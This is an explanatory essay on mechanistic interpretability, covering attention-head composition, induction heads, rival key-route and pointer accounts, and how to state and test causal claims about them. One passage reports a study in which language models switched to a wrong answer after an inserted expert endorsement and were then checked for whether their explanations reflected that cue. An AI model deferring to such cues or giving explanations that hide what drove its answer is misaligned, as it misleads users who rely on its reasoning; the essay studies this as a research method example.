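# Plausible theory and tested mechanism: how to establish which route carries information to an attention head

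## Background: how an attention head chooses where to look

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, and it examines the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a good part of it concerns a component called the attention head. An attention head copies information from some positions in a text to others. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, which determine how much it copies from each. Researchers can read these weights directly, but explaining them is harder. The usual explanation describes a route in which an earlier component wrote certain information to a certain place and the head reads it from there through one of its inputs.

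### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector called an embedding, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The embedding does not depend on the surrounding words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a context-free definition, since "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

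The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind of component replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

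$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each later term is what the attention heads or the MLP of layer $k$ added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that models apply when a component reads the stream. For any single input the rescaling comes close to a fixed linear step followed by multiplication by one number, so the picture of a sum survives it.

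Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate out what each component contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and everything one component passes to a later one goes through it. A head works in a small part of this space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Different heads can therefore write in different directions without disturbing one another, and what they write stays there unless a later component cancels it. The vector at one position can hold both "this token is B" and "the token before this one was A", and a later head can read one without the other.

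Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP at position 2 reads only the vector at position 2. So if the residual stream at position 2 contains information about the token at position 1, some attention head moved it there, and we can ask which one. A head reads the other positions as they are at its own layer, so it can only use information that earlier layers have already put there.

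### Query, key and value

An attention head reads the residual stream through three learned matrices. At the destination, the position to which it will write, it forms a query. At each source, meaning the destination itself and every position before it, it forms a key and a value. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query represents what counts as a match for the destination. The key represents what a source offers for matching, and the value is what the head copies from that source if it gives it weight. People often compare the key to a label and the value to the contents behind it. The head computes both from the same vector $x_j$ but with different matrices, so it can select a position for one property and copy an unrelated one.

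The rest of the computation follows the recipe of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

1. For each source $j$, take the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. This is the attention score. It is large when the query and the key point the same way.
2. Divide every score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query, and apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

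$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

3. Add up the values in proportion to the weights: $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
4. Multiply by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and add the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The sums stop at $i$ because left-to-right language models block attention to later positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of the query and key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. Their heads had 64 dimensions, so they divided by 8. Newer models change some details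 (in Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share their keys and values), but the query, key and value have the same roles.

Steps 1 and 2 use only queries and keys to determine where the head reads, and steps 3 and 4 determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they record every attention pattern in a model with attention heads but no MLPs, then run the model again with those patterns held fixed. The output is then a linear function of the input tokens, apart from layer normalisation, so all the other nonlinearity in the original run came from computing where to read.

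### Three ways for one head to affect another

A later head reads a stream that earlier heads have written to. It reads through three matrices, so an earlier head's output can reach it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues named Q-, K- and V-composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) restates the definitions. In Q-composition, the earlier output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what the later head attends to. In K-composition, it passes through the key matrix and changes how a source position matches incoming queries. In V-composition, it passes through the value matrix and changes what information the later head carries from the positions it attends to.

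Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern. V-composition leaves that pattern unchanged and combines two movements of information into one. If one head copies information from position 1 to position 2, and a later head copies it from position 2 to position 4, the pair in effect copies it from position 1 to position 4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

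A little algebra shows why Q- and K-composition are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose the stream at each position is the sum of an embedding $e$ and something $u$ that earlier heads wrote. Write $M$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The score between destination 4 and source 2 is then

$$(e_4 + u_4)^\top M (e_2 + u_2) = e_4^\top M e_2 + e_4^\top M u_2 + u_4^\top M e_2 + u_4^\top M u_2$$

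The first term compares the two tokens directly. The second uses what an earlier head wrote at the source, which enters through the key (K-composition). The third uses what an earlier head wrote at the destination, which enters through the query (Q-composition). The last term combines both earlier heads' outputs. The softmax receives only the sum of these terms. In a deep model, the sum at each end has many more parts, and the number of terms is the product of the two counts, so fifty contributions at each end give 2,500 terms in a single score.

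### Induction

The best-studied case of composition is the induction head. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after reading "Anna Oslo", a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo" (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*).

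Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. A follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), explains the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: if B followed A earlier in the text, it will probably follow A again. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so the head doesn't need to store which words tend to go together. To check this, Olsson and colleagues test for induction on repeated sequences of random tokens. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help there, so a head that merely favours plausible next words would fail.

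They also define an induction head by what it does on such sequences. They chose this definition because tracing the mechanism through the weights gets much harder in large models with MLPs. It therefore covers any head that attends to the right place and promotes the right token, by whatever mechanism. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) use a similar measure in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Their sequences pair items with labels, as in "A 0 B 1 A", and they score a head by its attention weight from the fifth token to the second, the correct label, minus its weight from the fifth to the fourth, the wrong label.

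### The standard explanation, step by step

The shortest sequence that shows the behaviour is A B C A, at positions 1 to 4. The model has to predict the token after position 4, and the induction head at position 4 attends to position 2. How does the head find position 2?

At the bottom of the model, a head could not match position 4 to position 2, because the embedding at position 2 encodes B, the embedding at position 4 encodes A, and the two have nothing in common. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason induction takes two layers of attention. An earlier step has to combine information about A and B before the match is possible.

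The standard explanation, which we can call the key-route account, relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. From each position, this head attends one position back and writes the identity of the token it finds there into the residual stream, alongside the current position's own token. At position 2 it writes, in effect, "the previous token was A", at position 3 "the previous token was B", and at position 4 "the previous token was C".

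The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at position 4 from the token there, which is A, and forms its keys from the labels. The query for A matches the key that records A as predecessor, which only position 2 has. Positions 1 and 4 hold the token A itself, but the head's key matrix reads the part of the stream that holds the label, not the part that holds the position's own token. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a shift in which the keys come from tokens one place back, so a query for A matches the position after A. The value matrix reads the token at position 2 rather than the label, so the head copies B.

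Suppose the match gives position 2 a score of 4 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, and the other three positions score 0. (In a head with 64 dimensions, the raw dot product would be 32.) The exponential of 4 is about 54.6 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so position 2 gets a weight of 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.95.

| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head | Score at position 4 | Weight | Weight with the match removed |
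|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

The last column shows what happens if the label disappears and nothing replaces it. All four scores are then 0, so the head spreads its weight evenly. Its output changes from almost pure B to half A (because A occurs twice), a quarter B and a quarter C, so it no longer favours the right answer.

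The example is simpler than a trained model in two respects. First, models often place a special start token before the text, which would supply the missing label at position 1. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to this token when they find no match. Its value vector is small, so the head adds very little. Removing the match in such a model would probably send the weight to the start token instead of spreading it out. Second, the example has only four positions. With 1,000 positions, a score of 4 against 999 zeros would give a weight of only about 0.05, and the head would need a score of nearly 10 to get back to 0.95.

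In this account, the previous-token head acts on the induction head through the key alone. The query needs no information from an earlier head, because the token A is already visible at position 4. Whether the key alone is enough depends on the kind of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Every blank starts with the same embedding, so a query formed from that embedding alone could not specify which neighbour to match. In the induction heads selected from six such models, first-layer heads wrote information about the neighbouring token at both the query and key positions, and the match used the query and key information together. This combined term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.

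The key-route account is still the standard one. Barez and colleagues present it in their survey of November 2026, but warn that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Cheng and colleagues apply it to hybrid models, in which a recurrent layer or a short-range attention layer can replace the previous-token head. They also point out that one token of context is sometimes too little. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so the label has to include earlier context to distinguish them.

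But the attention pattern alone does not establish this account. Running the model gives the weight of 0.95, which several different computations could produce. Scores of 10, 6, 6 and 6 give the same weights as 4, 0, 0 and 0, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even a known score of 4 could come from different terms of the sum. It could come entirely from the label in the key, or it could come from the query if an earlier head had brought the position of the first A to the second A and the induction head attended one position after the first A. Elhage and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote.

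Correct output is even weaker evidence. When Cheng and colleagues gave a small hybrid model a strong recurrent memory, it kept recalling the right token even though little information about the predecessor reached the source position, because the memory layer delivered the answer directly at the end of the text. The label in the key is therefore a hypothesis about what produced the head's 0.95. How could we show that this hypothesis is true of a particular head in a particular model?

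## Stating the claim so that an experiment could refute it

"The head finds its target through the key" sounds like one claim, but it contains several, and they need different evidence. For the induction head in the sequence A B C A, we can separate six:

1. The head shows the pattern: from the second A, it attends to B.
2. The head matters to the output: without it, the model gives B a lower probability.
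3. A named earlier head, the previous-token head, influences the induction head.
4. That influence enters through the key.
5. What enters through the key is the identity of the previous token.
6. Nothing else contributes much to where the head attends.

### How one claim can hold while the next fails

A head can attend to B with a weight of 0.95 and hardly affect the prediction, because the vector it copies may be very small or a later layer may cancel what it wrote. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same point about single neurons in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. A neuron can respond very selectively to one kind of input, yet the network may perform almost as well after researchers remove it.

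Even if the induction head matters, it may get none of its information from the previous-token head we named. A model can have several previous-token heads, and a different one may supply the information. In the hybrid models that Cheng and colleagues studied, a recurrent layer could supply it instead.

The named head may influence the induction head's value or query instead of its key. The query route would fit the pointer account, in which an earlier head brings the position of the first A to the second A. Removing the named head altogether can't distinguish these cases, because that cuts off all three routes at once.

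Even if the influence enters through the key, it could carry something other than the previous token's identity. For example, if every test prompt begins with the token that later repeats, the head should always attend to position 2, so a key that encoded only position would pass every test.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the cue again when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, one direction in the model's activations predicted the cue very well, and editing the activations along it changed the explanation step more than editing along a random direction did. As a further control, Eftekharizadeh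 fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, so that it held no information about which option the expert had named. Edits along this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the cue said.

The sixth claim can fail even when the first five are true. In the four-position example, B's attention score is 4 higher than the others. If the label in the key supplies 2.5 of that lead and another signal supplies 1.5, removing the label would cut the weight on B from 0.95 to 0.60. The label would be a real cause with a clear effect, but the head would still attend mostly to B without it.

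Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's three levels: what goes together, what happens when we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. An attention pattern belongs to the first level, while claims 2 to 5 belong to the second and need interventions. Joshi and colleagues also note that if removing a set of components changes the model's behaviour, this shows the effect of that removal on the tested prompts, but doesn't show that the behaviour is located only in those components.

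### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it does happen. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces the distinction to William Dray's 1957 response to Carl Hempel. Hempel held that an explanation shows that an event had to occur. Dray pointed out that people sometimes want an explanation because what happened seemed impossible, and then it is enough to show that it was possible. Robert Brandon later treated the difference as one of evidence. He listed five kinds of evidence that a full explanation of a biological adaptation needs, including evidence that selection occurred and that the trait is heritable. An account that has some but not all of them explains only how the trait might have arisen.

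Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, applies the distinction to mechanisms. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and worked as described. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit what researchers already know about the parts.

Craver's main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The equation predicted the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other features. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical interpretation of the factor $m^3h$ in its term for the sodium current. Three particles in the cell membrane had to move into place, each with probability $m$, and a fourth, blocking particle had to be absent, with probability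 $h$. But they wrote that the equation's success was no evidence for this interpretation, because they thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the pulse equally well. Biologists later established that the real mechanism involves protein channels that change shape. They did so by isolating the channels, sequencing them, blocking them with drugs and recording from them one at a time.

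Like those particles, the key-route account describes parts that would produce the attention pattern, but so does the pointer account. Craver observes that two possible mechanisms can behave identically under normal conditions and differ once someone disturbs the system. For a language model, the normal condition is an ordinary run on ordinary text. To get different predictions from the two accounts, we have to disturb the model in a way that its usual inputs don't.

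Craver also warns about filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that stand in for an activity nobody has described. They are harmless as reminders of work still to do, but become a problem when people forget that they are provisional. In "the induction head uses the previous-token head", the word "uses" is a filler because it doesn't specify what the information is or which input it enters through.

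### From an intuition to a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos similarly argued that research on neural networks relied too much on intuition. Their case studies were maps that highlight "important" parts of an input and the study of single neurons. A picture can make a network's behaviour feel understood without ruling anything out. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could be proved wrong, and they illustrated this by rewriting one hypothesis in steps from very weak to strong.

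We can do the same for induction. "The previous-token head is important for induction" is very weak, since almost any damage to the model would seem to confirm it. "Removing the previous-token head lowers the induction head's attention to B" is better, but it doesn't specify the route. A strong version is: "If we replace only what the previous-token head sends to the induction head's key at B, using its output from a prompt with a different token before B, the attention weight on B falls by at least half. The corresponding replacement at the query changes it by less than a tenth." A smaller fall from the key replacement or a larger change from the query replacement would refute this.

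The field has improved since 2020, though perhaps not enough. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the claims of causal and mechanistic studies are weakly to moderately falsifiable. They add that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the true cause.

### How much a result should change our minds

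A short calculation shows what a refutable claim gains. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that before any experiment we consider the key-route account four times as likely as the pointer account, so the odds are 4 to 1. We then look at the attention pattern and find that the head attends to B. Both accounts predicted this with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

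$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.95}{0.95} = \frac{4}{1}$$

The odds are unchanged, and a thousand more prompts of the same kind won't change them, because each one also multiplies the odds by 1.

Now remove only what the previous-token head contributes to the induction head's key. If the key-route account is right, the attention should leave B. We give that a probability of 0.9 and not 1, because another head might supply the same label. If the pointer account is right, the head finds B through its query and the attention should stay, so we give its leaving a probability of 0.05. Suppose it leaves:

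$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.05} = \frac{72}{1}$$

If these are the only two accounts, the probability of the key route rises from 80 percent to almost 99 percent. If the attention had stayed on B, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.95, and the odds would have become about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the pointer account.

We would have learned less from a vaguer test. Suppose we had removed the previous-token head altogether and checked only whether induction got worse. Since the head probably does other things too, the probability of that decline under the pointer account might be 0.6. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the odds would reach only 6 to 1.

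The figure of 72 to 1 compares only two accounts. If the key carried a position instead of a token's identity, removing the contribution would have the same effect, so the experiment can't separate those two possibilities. The figure also depends on the 0.05 being right. If deleting part of a key disrupts the head so much that its attention scatters half the time, whichever route carries the information, the 0.05 should have been about 0.5, and the odds rise only to 7.2 to 1. We can't determine from the measured drop which number is right.

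### Validation is not identification

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) makes this point about the whole field. Lin and Liu distinguish validation, which reports what changed when researchers intervened, from identification, which gives the reasons that change supports one mechanism over others. They model their proposal on econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect have to state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data.

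In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. The method assumes that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway, and that the chosen metric reflects the property the claim is about. A large patching effect can occur when any of these assumptions is false.

To see how often researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. One coder judged each paper. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included what the audit counted as a falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation metric as causal support without separating validation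 from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate.

A second audit, which covered 30 papers and used two coders, again found no dedicated section. Under a strict rule, 19 of the papers counted as substituting validation for identification, and under a permissive rule, 26 did.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so their results don't show how common the problem is. The second audit is weaker than its size suggests, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has a particular section, so zero out of 30 was close to inevitable. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The more useful finding is that eight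 of the first ten papers at least partly blurred the two questions. The argument doesn't depend on these counts, because measuring a patching effect wouldn't test the assumptions behind it even if every paper stated them.

### What to declare beforehand

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change. Joshi and colleagues ask for the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and for the kind of intervention that would measure it. For claim 4, a declaration might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

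| To declare | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average change in the attention weight from the second A to B when we replace only what the previous-token head sends to the key at B |
| Replacement | The same head's output at the same position in a prompt where a different token precedes B |
| Prompts | 1,000 sequences of random tokens, with the repeated token at varying positions; no claim about ordinary text |
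| Assumptions | The altered key resembles keys that the model produces by itself; no other component makes up for the change |
| Failure | The weight on B falls by less than half, or the corresponding replacement at the query lowers it as much |

The intervention in the table is path patching, which changes one chosen connection between two components and leaves the others alone.

A researcher who can choose between scores and weights after seeing the data can make the same result look large or small. If B's score lead falls from 4 to 3, the key has lost a quarter of its effect, but in the four-position example the weight on B only falls from 0.95 to 0.87.

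Joshi and colleagues also want authors to describe the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In the example, a label that held the whole previous token and a label that held only its first letter would give the same result if every replacement also changed the first letter. Saying so takes one sentence, and the next researcher can then see which prompts to build.

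### Thresholds fixed in advance

A failure condition works only if nobody changes it after the analysis starts. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of patching single components.

The predictions were meant to come from attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without running it. The estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the activation. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was negative in three of five models trained from different random seeds (−0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585). On Pythia-70m, a small public language model, it was 0.05. McCann's explanation is that training has already brought the model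 close to a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is tiny and noisy. Extrapolating linearly from such a gradient to a large change gives a poor estimate.

Each of the five correlations rests on only ten components, so values around −0.2 are hard to distinguish from zero. It is safer to conclude that attribution patching failed to predict the effects than that it reliably predicted the reverse. Without the threshold, someone who had trained only the fifth model could have reported its correlation of 0.585 as moderate support for the method.

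McCann then replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the whole path between the two activations, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. The new predictor could not have failed, because the sum mathematically equals the effect of the ablation, apart from small numerical error. McCann acknowledges this and says that three of the four thresholds pass by construction on the model used to build the description. The fourth, on behaviour, was a real test, and the model missed it by a factor of 1.74. When McCann used the description of one model to predict patching effects in the others, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold. Before fixing a threshold, a researcher should therefore check that some possible result would fall short of it.

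Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three groups to guard against changes of method: one for developing methods, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for a single final analysis. A method that failed in the final analysis could not be replaced by another. A failed test left the claim "not established" only for the pathway tested. Similarly, if changing one head's contribution to an induction head's key has no effect, the label may still reach the key from another head.

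A fourth model did pass on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, which could also explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and the problem together and did not change the criterion.

### Guidelines that someone else can check

Declared thresholds also let an outsider check the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn the same mathematical operation. Their methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results directly. A third paper later found that both were partly right.

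Lan and colleagues propose that researchers develop shared guidelines on a public platform and keep revising them. Their example for activation patching has ten steps. The auditor first defines the behaviour and the hypotheses, then checks that the altered prompts still look like normal text and measurably change the model's behaviour. Later, the auditor reproduces some of the results and repeats the analysis with other metrics, prompts and random seeds. For claims about circuits, Lan and colleagues also suggest setting tolerances in advance, such as how much performance may fall when the model computes only through the proposed circuit.

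Lan and colleagues illustrate the value of this with an invented medical study, in which a model labels patient descriptions as urgent or not urgent. The study measures success by the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors instead use the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one. The causal claim therefore fails, although the rest of the design is sound. Lan and colleagues stress that passing such an audit doesn't prove a study correct, and they worry that a checklist could create a false sense of rigour.

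### The case for loose stories

Some researchers will object that it is too early to demand a refutable claim when nobody knows what the parts of a system are. A strict hypothesis may be strict about the wrong thing, while a loose story at least suggests where to look. Philosophy of science offers some support for this objection. Pearson cites David Resnik, who considers how-possibly explanations incomplete but values them for setting a research agenda. Patrick Forber goes further and treats some of them as complete, because they aim only to show that an outcome is consistent with certain information.

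The history of the action potential also supports the objection. Craver describes how, at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. The speculation they distrusted turned out to be right. If Bertil Hille and others had waited for firm evidence before talking about channels, that evidence might have taken longer to find.

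But Hille's group went beyond a suggestive word by proposing several possible mechanisms and using experiments and theory to exclude them. The answer to the objection is that a loose story does no harm as long as its authors present it as one. Lin and Liu would apply their rules only to papers that use causal language, and Eftekharizadeh's first group of questions left plenty of room for trial and error. Lan and colleagues agree that mechanistic interpretability benefited from a free-form start, but they think the field now has enough experience to start developing standards, provided that these stay minimal and open to revision. Olsson and colleagues showed the right restraint when they defined induction heads by behaviour alone.

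This answer seems right to me only if exploration produces more than one account, since a researcher needs to know what the rival accounts predict to say which result would refute the key-route account. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025), a philosophy paper, distinguishes two purposes of how-possibly explanations.

*Elucidating and embedding* calls an explanation elucidating if it describes one process that could produce the result, and embedding if it places the result within a constrained space of possibilities. For an attention head, the possibilities are the routes that would produce the same pattern.

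## Listing the other routes that would produce the same attention pattern

In the sequence A B C A, the induction head at position 4 has to give position 2 the highest score, so its query must match the key there in some way. In the key-route account, the query and key match on the token A. The attention pattern would look the same if they matched on a position, on B itself, or on several things at once. The information that A came before B could also reach the key without a previous-token head.

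### The pointer account

The best-known rival reverses the order of the work. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe it side by side with the key-route account. On our example it runs as follows:

1. An earlier head at position 4 looks for other copies of the token there and finds A at position 1. Researchers call this a duplicate-token head.
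2. The head copies the position of that A to position 4.
3. The induction head's query matrix turns "position 1" into "position 2".
4. The key at position 2 holds that position's own number, so it matches.
5. The value matrix reads the token at position 2, and the head copies B.

No previous-token head takes part, and the match depends on Q-composition instead of K-composition.

Step 3 needs a fixed matrix that adds one to any position, which is possible because of the way many models encode position. A simple code represents position $p$ by the pair $(\cos\theta p, \sin\theta p)$, like the hand of a clock that turns by an angle $\theta$ at every step. Moving one position forward always means the same rotation, and a rotation is a linear map that the query matrix can contain. If the duplicate-token head has copied position $p$, the rotated query and the key at position $j$ have the dot product

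$$\cos\theta(j - p - 1)$$

which is largest at $j = p + 1$, the position after the earlier copy.

With $\theta$ = 90 degrees, $p = 1$ and a scaling factor of 4, positions 1 to 4 get scores of 0, 4, 0 and −4. After the softmax, B has a weight of 0.96, against 0.95 in the worked example of the key-route account. Nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the pattern. (A single hand that turns 90 degrees per step returns to the same place every four positions, so position 6 would match too. Practical codes combine many hands that turn at different speeds.)

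In step 1, the duplicate-token head may also attend to its own position, because position 4 holds an A too. *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. When a token has occurred once before, this head gives about half its attention weight to each copy. Here it would copy a mixture of positions 1 and 4, which the rotation would turn into a mixture of 2 and 5. The head can't attend to position 5, which lies in the future, so the mixture would still point mainly to B. But the score on B would fall from 4 to about 2, and its weight to about 0.71, unless the induction head's matrices made up for it.

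Both accounts require a step of one position, but in the key-route account position only determines where the previous-token head attends, while the pointer account requires copying the position itself.

### Architectures that rule it out

A head can copy only what its value matrix reads from the residual stream. The pointer account therefore requires the stream to contain position information that a value matrix can read. GPT-2 meets this requirement because it adds a learned position vector to each token embedding before the first layer.

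The small models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads don't meet this condition. They add a position vector to a copy of the stream just before computing queries and keys, but not before computing values. A previous-token head still works in such a model because it can compare positions through its queries and keys. A duplicate-token head can attend to the first A but can't copy its position, because the values don't include it. Olsson and colleagues rule out the pointer account in their own small models for the same reason.

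Rotary attention, which many newer models use, also keeps position out of the stream at the start. It rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the score becomes

$$q_i^\top R(i-j)\, k_j$$

where $R(i-j)$ is a rotation set by the distance between the two positions. A head can learn to prefer a distance of 1, which is all a previous-token head needs. The values aren't rotated, so again the mechanism itself supplies nothing for a duplicate-token head to copy.

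For these models, the architecture seems to settle the matter before any experiment only if we assume that a model's stream contains no positional information unless its designers put it there.

### Position that the model works out for itself

Even without position vectors, a left-to-right model gets some information about position from its causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that with neither the mask nor position vectors, shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the outputs. With the mask, a token at position 4 can attend to four vectors, while one at position 100 can attend to a hundred.

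A head could count positions by spreading its attention evenly and copying a mark that only the start token carries. At the $t$-th position the start token gets a weight of $1/t$, so the size of the copied mark determines $t$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves, using the start token in this way, that a wide enough MLP can recover the absolute position from such an attention output. If later layers don't overwrite the result, their heads can attend by relative distance. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

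Language models trained without position vectors can still learn token positions. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) examined such models with 1.3 billion parameters. A probe, a small predictor trained on the model's internal vectors, could estimate a token's position from them. The information built up over the first few layers. In a smaller experiment, *Real-Time Research Recording* shows a two-layer toy model without position vectors learning to predict the previous token, which requires some information about token order.

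GPT-2 Small receives position vectors but relies on them less than one would expect. Averaging them in groups of ten gives every position in a group the same vector, so the vectors still encode the order of the groups but not the order within them. This leaves the model's output almost unchanged, and performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. The main previous-token heads still attend one position back, although the position vectors no longer distinguish that position from its neighbours. For the clearest of these heads, in layer 4, the missing information comes from earlier layers. When every fifth position can't attend to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, the layer-4 head's pattern is also disturbed.

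Rotary models also carry position information in the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimates it in Pythia, a family of public rotary models, at sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method feeds the model 32 sequences, each with a start token and 127 random tokens, then averages the stream across sequences at each position, halfway through the model. Because the tokens are random, only position varies systematically. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this part of the stream to the first position. The token there can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on that token alone.

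Rotary attention therefore makes the pointer account less likely but doesn't rule it out. The same is true of models that add position only to queries and keys, because they also have a causal mask. The evidence doesn't establish that rederived position is exact enough for a pointer, which has to distinguish B from the token after it. With the counting head above, the marks at positions 101 and 102 differ by about 0.0001, and a later component would have to amplify that difference without amplifying noise. A previous-token head needs much less precision because it uses only the local order.

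Rederived position also complicates testing. In GPT-2 Small, we can read the position code after the first layers by feeding the model one word repeated 1,024 times. This code traces a different helix from the original position vectors, though it lies in almost the same directions. An experimenter who removed only the original vectors could leave a working pointer in place and wrongly conclude that the head doesn't use one.

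### Whether trained models do induction this way

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of the pointer mechanism in GPT-2. They describe an earlier head that attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position vectors, and an induction head that rotates the result one token forward. Their description is short and includes no measurements, so a reader can't judge how much of GPT-2's induction this mechanism accounts for. Li and colleagues treat both mechanisms as known from earlier work and focus on the pointer version because it resembles a model of human memory. They don't add a new test of which mechanism a given head uses.

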